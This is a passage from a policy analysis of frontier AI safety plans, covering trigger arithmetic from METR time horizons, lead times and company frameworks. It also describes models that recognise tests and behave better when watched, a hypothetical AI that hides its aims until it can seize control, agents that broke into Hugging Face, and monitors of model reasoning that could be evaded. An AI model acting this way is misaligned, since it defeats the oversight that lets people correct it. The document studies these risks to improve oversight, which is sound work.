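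Embedded evaluators see more than an auditor who reads a finished report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

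METR's first results show why this is worth having. On 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic declared its threshold met. It isn't clear whether METR's work prompted the declaration, but Anthropic would have found it awkward to deny the acceleration. Readers still had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

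Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners belong to agencies that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR has no power to make a company respond when it reaches a trigger, though it can tell the public that the company has reached one.

Only law gives outsiders that power. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so they must act on a specific trigger for as long as it stays in the framework. That also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than anything new, so a company that retreats from a promise can also weaken the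 law.

The strongest objection to binding triggers is that a developer that obeys them could fall behind the others. A government could remove that objection by applying the same triggers to every developer. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. President Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

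## Will the warning come in time?

Even if a government made every developer obey the same triggers, those triggers would fail if nothing visible happened before the harm, if staff couldn't tell what they were seeing, or if the response took longer than the time left. How early the triggers must fire depends on how fast AI abilities grow.

### How early a trigger must fire

For the coastal town, the trigger was the failure level minus the distance the sea could rise during the lead time. Subtraction suits something that rises by a similar amount each year. If a quantity keeps doubling, planners have to divide instead. Suppose a measure of AI ability becomes dangerous at level H and doubles every D months. Staff check it every I months, and the response takes L months. In the worst case the measure passes the trigger just after a check. Staff find out I months later and need another L months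 to respond, by which time the measure has doubled (L + I)/D times. The trigger therefore has to be no higher than

trigger = H ÷ 2^((L + I)/D).

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

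The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, a developer that monitored its models continuously and needed 12 months to respond would have to set its trigger at a tenth of the danger level. If it checked only every three months, the trigger would fall to an eighteenth. Testing typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and adding two weeks would lower the trigger to about a twentieth.

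For other cases, the table gives the trigger as a share of the danger level, with checks every three months. The doubling time before 2024 was close to seven months.

| Doubling time | 3-month lead time | 12-month lead time | 24-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1/1.8 | 1/4.4 | 1/14 |
| 3.6 months | 1/3.2 | 1/18 | 1/181 |
| 1.8 months | 1/10 | 1/323 | 1/32,768 |

Suppose a developer decided that a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would be dangerous. With a 12-month lead time, it should have started its response at about 9 hours, which public models have already passed. If the trend continues, their horizon will grow from 27 hours to 167 in about nine and a half months, so a 12-month response begun now would finish too late. With a two-year lead time, the trigger would have been 55 minutes, roughly the horizon of the best models in March 2025. Some safeguards may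 take that long. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from state-backed attackers could mean pausing for years.

People disagree widely about which level is dangerous, but if two experts' estimates differ tenfold, their predictions of when models will reach the dangerous level differ by only 12 months.

A change of pace is harder to plan for. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A developer that relied on the historical pace would have set its trigger between a fifth and a quarter of the danger level. At the present pace, models would go from the trigger to the danger level in less than eight months. If three of those months passed before the next check, the developer would have less than five months for a response that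 takes twelve.

Forecasters were still being surprised in November 2026. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected". In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. By 10 November all of them expected this in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Within a week of a single report, their forecasts had moved by about as much as a typical lead time. That report relied on data that only Anthropic and its chosen evaluators could see.

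London's planners face much slower change. On the highest official projection, the sea would rise by about 6 centimetres between the Environment Agency's five-yearly reviews. At the current pace, AI time horizons would grow about 100,000-fold in the same five years. Nobody should expect that pace to hold for so long, but an AI plan reviewed every five years, or even every year, is in practice a fixed plan.

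A developer gains most by shortening its lead time. If it designs, tests and pays for a safeguard in advance, so that it can switch it on in three months instead of twelve, it can raise the trigger from an eighteenth of the danger level to about a third. In May 2025, Anthropic could act on its doubts about biological weapons because its classifiers were nearly ready. A developer can also shorten the interval between checks by testing models during training instead of after release.

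Pausing is different because it takes only hours or days to start, so a developer can use it to make up for a late trigger. The developer with under five months left could still finish its safeguard in time if it paused for more than seven months. By comparison, OpenAI's pause in the autumn lasted four weeks.

### What time horizons leave out

The calculation relies on time horizons, which are a partial guide to danger. Unlike most work, METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff judged none of those evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics,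 where answers are easy to check and models are therefore easy to train.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from two developers. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work lag the chart by a factor of 33 but grow at the same pace, developers have about 18 months longer than the chart implies. Naam thinks they have longer still, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

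This is reassuring about AI taking over research, which needs judgment, but less so about hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Developers therefore need a separate signpost for each danger. They should also measure their unreleased models, which are more capable than the public ones and do much of their research.

The readings are also imprecise. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A developer with a trigger at 20 hours could not have said whether the model had reached it. The developer could instead act when the top of the interval reaches the trigger, but with an interval that wide it would act about nine months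 earlier than if it used the central estimate. Two months after that estimate, METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable readings above 16 hours, and it did not publish results from harder tasks until November. At a doubling every 3.6 months, horizons more than tripled between the warning and those results.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, which would put the trigger somewhere between a fourteenth and a twenty-fifth instead of an eighteenth. But a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis couldn't rule out.

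A tenth of the time horizon also doesn't mean a tenth of the danger. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that in METR's own data, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trigger rule needs the horizon to grow at a steady pace, even if the steps aren't equally difficult. Fithian's result is a reason to expect that pace to vary, so a developer should recalculate its triggers whenever the doubling time changes.

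### The grey zone

A warning can arrive early and still leave people unsure what it means. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which it is no longer possible to make a good case that a risk is low, but not yet possible to convince most people that it is high. His example is Anthropic, which was unsure in May 2025 whether its new model could help people make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a good deal of research, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

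A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 shows why the zone is so wide. The researchers had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, some with AI models and the internet and others with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed, to 2.6.

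The participants used the models available in the summer of 2025. Developers had released better ones by the time the results came out. A larger trial would take longer, so its results would be even further out of date.

Karnofsky expects developers to spend a long time in the grey zone. He concludes that a company shouldn't commit to pausing there, because outsiders would mostly think it was raising a false alarm. Someone more worried about the danger could accept the same description and conclude that developers should act before they leave the zone, because acting later may do little good. The evidence can't show which conclusion is right, so the outcome depends on what a developer does by default when it is unsure. An adaptive plan should state that default for each danger.

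Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting on less evidence than regulators usually demand. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small fault can spread from one to the next. In such systems, the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the burdens of acting early tend only to add up. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures help most before anyone has complete information and may be useless afterwards.

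As an invented example, suppose infections double every four days, so that acting two weeks late means about 11 times as many infections. Suppose also that acting now does 1 unit of harm whether or not the outbreak is real, while waiting does 11 units if it is real and none if it isn't. Acting now is then worthwhile once the chance that the outbreak is real exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so a government that waited until an outbreak was more likely than not would act too late.

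For AI, Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators might tighten safety standards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, instead of waiting for the final report. They limit the argument to risks that could spread quickly, and think that AI systems in closed settings are probably less dangerous. Many AI harms, such as bad medical advice, don't double every few days, and ordinary standards of evidence may be good enough for them. Early action on weak evidence will also produce false alarms, and people tend to ignore a trigger that is usually wrong, like the pilots who ignore the go-around rule.

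Kolt and colleagues prefer open-ended standards to rules that specify which evidence will cause regulators to act, because nobody can anticipate every case. This is in tension with their advice to act early. When the evidence is ambiguous, officials with an open-ended standard can always find another reasonable study to ask for before they act. A written rule that sets triggers for foreseen cases and lets officials act sooner in unforeseen ones would serve their purpose better.

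### Models that recognise tests

Dangerous abilities are hard to measure, and it is harder still to measure what a model would do with them if it can tell when it is being watched. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators regularly found that new models identified a scenario as a test, sometimes in their written reasoning, and that some behaved better when they did. A model that does this may simply have learned what graders want, without hiding anything. Either way, its good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it.

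Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims. A safe model always passes their test, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If a dangerous model usually recognises the test, and so passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 18%. The staff see the same clean result in both cases, so they should try to estimate how often a dangerous model would pass. Without that estimate, they can't tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

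Developers can estimate how often they would catch a model with hidden aims by training such models on purpose and counting how many another team detects. They don't have to wait for a real model to misbehave, so the catch rate can serve as a leading indicator, one that changes before harm occurs. If it falls from one generation of models to the next, the developer's other readings are becoming less trustworthy. As with staged sabotage, the catch rate for real cases is probably lower.

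### When there may be no warning

In the most pessimistic case, there will be no sign to recognise. Suppose an AI understood its situation and had aims that required taking control from people. While people could still shut it down, it would do better to behave well, earn more trust and wait than to act on those aims. Every signpost based on its behaviour would stay normal until it had a good chance of succeeding, and by then it would be too late for the developer to respond.

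Shah accepts that safety methods developed on AIs that can't take over must also work on AIs that can, but he expects the step between them to be small because researchers will by then have worked with AIs that almost could. If progress continued at its present pace and a developer trained a new model every two months, each model would have a time horizon about one and a half times as long as the last. Staff could adjust their methods for each new model, and only the last adjustment would have to work without a trial.

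His critics can reply that a small step in ability may greatly expand what an AI has the opportunity to do. If a bank vault opens only with two keys, a dishonest clerk who holds one of them can steal nothing, and for years has the same spotless record as an honest clerk. Giving the clerk the second key is a minor promotion, but the record is very little help in predicting what will happen next. Testing an AI that can almost take over is like watching the clerk with one key. If Lewis is right that there is no proper scale of ability, it will also be hard to show how small the last step is.

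But to wait successfully, an AI would have to keep its aims through repeated retraining and judge correctly when it could win. Earlier models with similar aims but poorer judgment might well try too soon and be caught, which would warn people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't wait until they could get away with it. They seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, though, so their behavior is weak evidence of how an AI seeking control would act.

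Shah is probably right about the distance, but his critics are right that other things matter too. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving a model a convincing but false opportunity to seize control. That works only if the model believes the opportunity is real, so this experiment, too, becomes less informative as models get better at recognizing tests.

### Steps that a developer can't take back

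In the invented comparison of strategies, continuing until a warning appeared did badly when alignment was hard and no warning came. Earlier triggers and shorter lead times don't help in that future, because there is no warning to respond to. For decisions it can't reverse, the developer needs to wait by default until it has positive evidence of safety, rather than go ahead unless it sees danger.

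The test calculation suggests how much evidence that would take. To lower the estimated chance of dangerous aims from 20% to 1%, a developer would need tests that a dangerous model passed no more than 4% of the time. The developer would also have to show, with planted aims or in some other way, that its tests were that good. An absence of incidents wouldn't count for much, since a dangerous AI that was waiting to act would also cause none.

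This rule could hold back a safe model for years, because the evidence might never become good enough. A company that waited alone would also probably lose its lead to one that didn't. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only a few decisions. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it within hours, so it can rely on monitoring and triggers for most releases. But it can't recall published model weights, and it couldn't count on regaining control after letting AI systems train their successors and run the company's security without human review.

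## Do developers' current documents amount to adaptive plans?

A developer that intends to wait for positive evidence before taking irreversible steps, and to rely on triggers for everything else, has to write both rules down. The leading companies already publish documents where such rules would belong, and the nine items drawn from the Thames plan are one way to judge those documents.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports alongside it. In September and November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published essays on slowing down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is in its second version, from April 2025. OpenAI decided in August to revise it, and on 30 November proposed limits on superintelligence. Google DeepMind published its safety paper in April 2025 and the third version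 of its Frontier Safety Framework that September.

### The assumptions

Google DeepMind has done the most to state its assumptions. Its 2025 paper listed the beliefs behind its approach, including that developers will keep building AI by broadly the present methods, that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, and that progress will be roughly continuous even if it speeds up. It gave evidence for these beliefs and explained how the approach used them. A planner could turn the list into signposts, but Google DeepMind didn't specify what measurement would lead it to conclude that progress had stopped being continuous. It also left some risks from superintelligence for later, so the list covers only part of the path to superintelligence.

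Anthropic takes the second view of planning in its own policy. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, rather than giving them a list of controls. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is the right default for irreversible steps. However, Anthropic addresses the most demanding of these requests to the whole industry and declines to promise to meet them alone.

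Anthropic's largest assumption is that people can build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives this belief as a reason for not stopping, along with AI's great benefits and the need to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a drastic branch in the plan, but he doesn't say what finding would change his mind or make anyone responsible for looking for one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it, and thinks he has to hold it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If Mowshowitz is right, somebody other than Amodei should judge whether the belief is still true.

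In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, OpenAI says its first goal is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI's main assumption, which is easier to miss, is that this researcher will be trustworthy, or at least checkable, before anyone has solved alignment. This was the fifth of Dickens's eight conditions. Elsewhere OpenAI writes that it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", which is sensible, but the goal as stated includes no fallback if the researcher is built before alignment is solved and staff can't tell whether to believe its results.

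### Signposts and triggers

Anthropic's most detailed trigger concerns AI that automates AI research. It can be reached in two ways. The first is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. For this second route, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still more acceleration. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, a model's effective scale grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold in a year.

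The word "expect" is valuable because it lets the company act before the acceleration shows up in a finished model, as it did in November. The definition has been less stable. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what models can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it and overall progress stays level. This ruled out a reading under which Anthropic might have reached the threshold sooner. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and it gives its reasons for the changes in a changelog. An outsider can therefore check whether the company was learning or moving the goalposts, which Shah conceded is otherwise difficult.

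Anthropic also found a good way to deal with a signpost that was becoming unreliable. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier research threshold, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A report is less burdensome than a pause, so doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold was enough reason to produce one.

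OpenAI's framework sets a more precise threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than human scientists. The leading indicator matters because the lagging one would come very late. At five times the pace of 2024, developers who took a year to build a safeguard would finish it after five years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

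Google DeepMind has built some lead time into its triggers. For each dangerous ability, it runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to flag a model that may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. This lead time covers the interval between tests but, unlike the coastal town's trigger, may not cover the time it takes to build a safeguard.

A precise trigger can still be a poor one. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that would allow it to release a model that lied less than half the time on a standard test of honesty. This threshold is easy to check, but xAI would have to explain why a model that lies 45% of the time is acceptable.

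### OpenAI's limits and what perplexity measures

In OpenAI's newest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say these limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should pass each threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. They want limits even if alignment succeeds, because something vastly beyond people's understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

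They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Developers already track this number, because the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, consists of lowering it.

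Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been more specific about a week earlier, when he published the company's scores. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes his forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear as models enter the range from 0.68 to 0.7. If he used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki didn't know what these capabilities would be. He also expected alignment tests to work less well in that range, because models would recognise them more often. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

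That is most of an adaptive entry, with a signpost, a rough range for the trigger, a warning that other signposts will be failing at the same time, and a kind of evidence that would let developers continue. The company's proposal of 30 November is vaguer. Altman and Brockman kept the idea that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that a limit doesn't constrain anyone until it has a number. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind, which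 explains why it would not bind itself permanently, but it could have named a provisional first limit for others to challenge.

Perplexity has some merit as a signpost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR evaluator who posts as Tenobrus and thinks perplexity is a much better measure than the amount of computing power used, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A legal threshold such as California's 10^26 operations would miss that progress.

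Log-perplexities from different companies' models aren't directly comparable if the models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln pᵢ is 700 for both. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second looks far more capable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was simple. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens does remove the difference, provided that everyone also uses the same test passage.

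Other faults are harder to fix. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could worsen a model's perplexity without much harm to the abilities the developer cares about. He added that a limit on pretraining leaves later training, including reinforcement learning, unrestricted. A developer kept below the limit would also keep accumulating better methods, he argued. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone could not be enough. A developer would therefore need to combine the limit with tests of finished models, which is consistent with Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements".

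### What happens when a trigger is reached

OpenAI's framework contains the clearest response in any of these documents. If a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the company must halt further development. A halt can make up for a late trigger, but the framework doesn't specify in advance what would justify resuming development, so OpenAI had to decide that for Astra.

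Google DeepMind's framework has a two-stage response to models that might pursue their own aims. When a model can reason well enough to undermine human control, automatic monitoring of its written reasoning may be sufficient. Once the model can do such reasoning in ways that monitors can't follow, the company thinks it may need further measures, which researchers are still developing. Google DeepMind has correctly identified the assumption that will fail, which is that monitors can follow the model's reasoning, and what would show that it had failed. But the company would need to restrict its models until the further measures worked, and it hasn't promised to.

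Anthropic lists five responses to its research threshold. It will complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, meet a stated standard in its own search for jailbreaks, and report publicly on all of this with outside review. The search has an admirably specific standard, which is that Anthropic's own testers should find more potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined.

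The Roadmap turns such intentions into goals. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the first goals by launching its security projects and completing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. A company can do both without making any model safer, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. It has promised to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them, and to discuss failures in its Risk Reports. That gives readers something to check, although the goals remain nonbinding.

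Anthropic has also written branches that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. "Highly capable" means past the research threshold that Anthropic declared met in November, so these branches may soon matter. But neither covers a close race in which some competitor is less careful. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". A close race is the most likely case, because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

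Amodei's November essay added a 14-day wait as a response to training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers time to study the new one. Two weeks is about the minimum METR needs for its tests. But the wait is fixed, and the essay doesn't specify any finding that would lengthen it.

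The version he proposes for legislation is closer to an adaptive plan. The wait would begin at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency, rather than the company, would decide whether to extend it substantially. The agency would still need to know what evidence would justify an extension.

Critics doubt that either version would gain much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that AI would be beyond anyone's control after six more generations of models, so the voluntary wait would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and estimated that a 14-day wait would gain only 37 days and a 60-day wait 126 days. The gain is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already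 in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. The exact numbers depend on a model of events that nobody has seen, but the reason the gain is small does not depend on that model. Amodei also presents the wait as only one of five principles, so he need not expect it to provide the whole year.

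Anthropic has taken one larger step without any trigger. Lotz reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. OpenAI had paused training after incidents, but Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes slow down early, but outsiders could not have predicted it and cannot know what would lead Anthropic to do it again.

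### Who decides, and how long it takes

Anthropic clearly assigns decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, who approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve. This extra check is well chosen because it applies to the argument a company under pressure is most likely to use. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide and a committee of the board oversees them. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies.

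The timing of Anthropic's Risk Reports is less satisfactory. They come three to six months apart, and at the recent pace, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold in that interval. The company partly makes up for this by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

None of the three gives the lead time for its major safeguards, so an outsider can't judge whether any trigger is early enough. Anthropic's first policy made some allowance for lead time by setting a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates of how further training would change the results, because the science of testing couldn't establish how large the buffer should be. That uncertainty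 would also have been a reason for a larger buffer.

In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. The early end of that range is March 2027. A planner who took the forecast seriously would list the safeguards that could be ready by then and decide what to restrict in the meantime. Anthropic committed to only one of Amodei's three steps on its own, which was to embed evaluators. They can report such a danger but can't prevent it. The other two steps required coordination among companies and then among governments.

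### The checklist applied

In the table, "yes" means a company's documents contain the item in a usable form, and "partly" means someone would have to add an important piece before acting on it. Quotation marks show the companies' own words.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and failure condition | Partly: keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", as an aim for the industry | Partly: people "remain in control of the future", with no measure of losing control | Partly: levels of dangerous ability, but none for much of the risk from superintelligence |
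| First actions | Yes: "maintain or improve" present protections; wait 14 days | Yes: safeguards before releasing models at the High level | Yes: train models against wrong aims, and monitor them |
| Load-bearing assumptions | Partly: "it is possible to build AI safely" | Partly: caution about "alignment by default" | Yes: a list, including roughly continuous progress |
| Signposts | Yes: "capability and alignment evaluations" | Yes: tests for each tracked danger; perplexity proposed | Yes: "early warning evaluations" |
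| Trigger values | Partly: "double the rate of progress"; most others rest on judgment | Partly: a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time; no first perplexity limit | Partly: an "alert threshold" for each danger, with values set outside the framework |
| Prepared action for each trigger | Partly: five measures at the research threshold; in a close race, "strongly consider pausing" | Partly: halt at Critical; "sufficient safeguards" undefined | Partly: monitor reasoning; the next measure is still research |
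| Who decides, and by when | Partly: two executives make "the ultimate determination", with no deadline for acting | Partly: leaders decide, on advice; nobody yet for the proposed limits | Partly: internal bodies, with no deadline |
| Lead time | No | No | Partly: alerts allow for the gap between tests |
| Revision rule | Yes: public changelog; reports every "3-6 months" | Partly: limits "can evolve", with no schedule | Partly: two revisions since 2024 |

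The three companies do best on signposts and first actions, which their staff need for daily work. They do worst on lead times and on linking a signpost reading to a response that someone must carry out by a set date. All three have parts of an adaptive plan for the dangers they can already test for, but much less for later stages.

### What critics say is missing, and the replies

These documents show that the companies do have plans, contrary to the harshest general criticism. The narrower complaint, that the plans leave out conditions, branches and commitments, is half right. The documents state conditions, but often without giving values for them. Anthropic's branches cover the two easier competitive situations and leave the hardest to judgment. OpenAI firmly commits to halting but sets no standard for resuming.

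*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests, release decisions and restrictions on use, and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The checklist would miss this omission. Each company does too little of this preparation because it bears the full cost of its own work while everyone shares the benefit. The paper recommends borrowing from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, where organisations agree on protocols beforehand and coordinate through standing bodies.

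The Hugging Face break-in supports this criticism, since OpenAI's framework was little help once the agents had escaped. There has been some progress since then. OpenAI's September proposals include common protocols for reporting incidents, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. People can use a hotline to report an incident, but they still need to have agreed beforehand who will shut down what.

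Anthropic responds to demands for firmer commitments with the common objection that competitors would continue anyway, and adds that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He favours stopping unilaterally and raising the alarm. Scott Alexander has recently argued against this position.

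Anthropic's argument against promising to stop unilaterally is serious. It is a much weaker reason for omitting the other items, because a company doesn't fall behind its rivals by estimating how long a safeguard takes to build, or by saying which test result would lead it to remove certain permissions from its agents. Shah's objection that nobody can foresee the right method years ahead doesn't justify those omissions either, because they concern systems the companies already run.

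### One sentence rewritten

OpenAI's second principle is that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The table below illustrates what a complete entry for one threshold might look like. Every number is invented, and OpenAI has not proposed this entry.

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | When our models reach a log-perplexity of 0.70 on the agreed test passages, our monitors will still catch at least 90% of sabotage by research agents. |
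| Signpost | Every month, outside evaluators have our newest internal model attempt sabotage in 1,000 runs and count the attempts that the monitors miss. |
| Trigger | The monitors miss more than 50. |
| Action | Research agents lose permission to change training code. We train no model past 0.70 until a replacement monitor has missed 50 or fewer in two monthly tests in a row. |
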